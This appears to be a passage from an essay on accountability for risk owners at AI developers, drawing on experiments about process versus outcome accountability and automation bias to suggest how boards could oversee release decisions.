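A company can judge a risk owner on how they made a decision (process accountability) or on what happened next (outcome accountability). In the hacking case, a company using process accountability would check whether the owner had read the test report, looked for evidence against the release and answered the testers' doubts. Under outcome accountability, it would check whether criminals had used the model.

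When accidents are rare, outcomes are a poor guide to how careful an owner is. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of a serious failure under a careful owner and a 6% chance under a careless one. After ten releases, about 82% of careful owners and 54% of careless ones will have a clean record. A board that judged only by outcomes would be satisfied with more than half of the careless owners and blame nearly a fifth of the careful ones.

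People who expect to be judged on outcomes also have little control over luck, so the prospect may make them anxious without showing them how to think better. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter for managers in business and government, describes experimental research that emphasises the benefits of judging process, but also points out blind spots in that research. Judging outcomes makes more sense when results arrive quickly and often, as they do for someone who makes hundreds of short-term forecasts. A developer could judge outcomes for false alarms or the time taken to fix a filter, where feedback is plentiful, and judge decisions about catastrophic risks mainly on process.

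### Supervising a machine

Risk owners at AI developers increasingly depend on automatic monitors and test results. People who use such tools can show automation bias, relying on the tool instead of checking other evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to act, but it missed six of the 100 events. On average, these students overlooked 2.4 of the six, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, they followed about four, although the researchers had told them that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate.

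Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid made them worse at catching its errors, which is much of a human supervisor's job.

Making people accountable seems to reduce automation bias, at least in the laboratory. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less of it among participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A thesis by Wilkins cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among accountable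 students.

The results are less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested how accountability affected pilots flying simulated routes in modern cockpits. Telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

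*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses this bias among radiologists and pilots, so expertise evidently does not eliminate it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary accountability among people overseeing AI agents.

### What a developer could copy

The experiments suggest naming a risk's owner before the test results arrive, while the owner has no position to defend. They also suggest that after a bad decision, someone other than the person who made it should decide whether to resume work. The staff who advised on June 27 that OpenAI's hacking test could continue would have been poor choices to approve the restart on July 7, because they had their earlier advice to defend.

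A board could judge the process by checking a random sample of approvals, including releases that went well. If it looked only at failures, owners would learn to prepare a defence for the cases most likely to go wrong. OpenAI's guidelines already count safety in the performance reviews of leaders in charge of training runs. These reviews would probably work better if they covered how a leader made decisions as well as whether the run caused trouble.

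It is harder to hide the answer that superiors want, because everyone at a company knows when its chief executive hopes to launch. The chief executive could at least stay out of the discussion until the owner has written down a decision and the reasons for it. The owner could then explain them to an outside assessor or a randomly chosen director, whose opinion would be harder to guess. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list many other choices that an employer of intelligence analysts would face, such as whether the audience should be collaborative or adversarial.

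### Students, strangers and executives

Most of these experiments used students or strangers, who faced small stakes for a few minutes. Darley and Latané stopped waiting after six minutes, and Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers could gain €0.90. A risk owner may face pressure from investors and colleagues for months, and a large bonus may depend on the launch. Over that time the owner will learn what the board likes to hear, and not knowing this is one of the conditions for helpful accountability.

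The two experiments with professionals in their own line of work are a further reason for caution. Accountability had no clear effect on the pilots, and it led some advertising staff to aim for acceptable answers rather than accurate ones. Two experiments can't establish that professionals respond differently from students, but of the experiments here, these are the closest to the situation of an executive deciding on a release.

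People could also be more likely to act in a real workplace than in a laboratory. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment could not talk to one another, and conversation might have led one of them to take charge. Engineers who notice a failing filter can ask who is dealing with it. But the students only had to walk down a corridor and tell an assistant that someone was ill, which is much easier than cancelling a launch.
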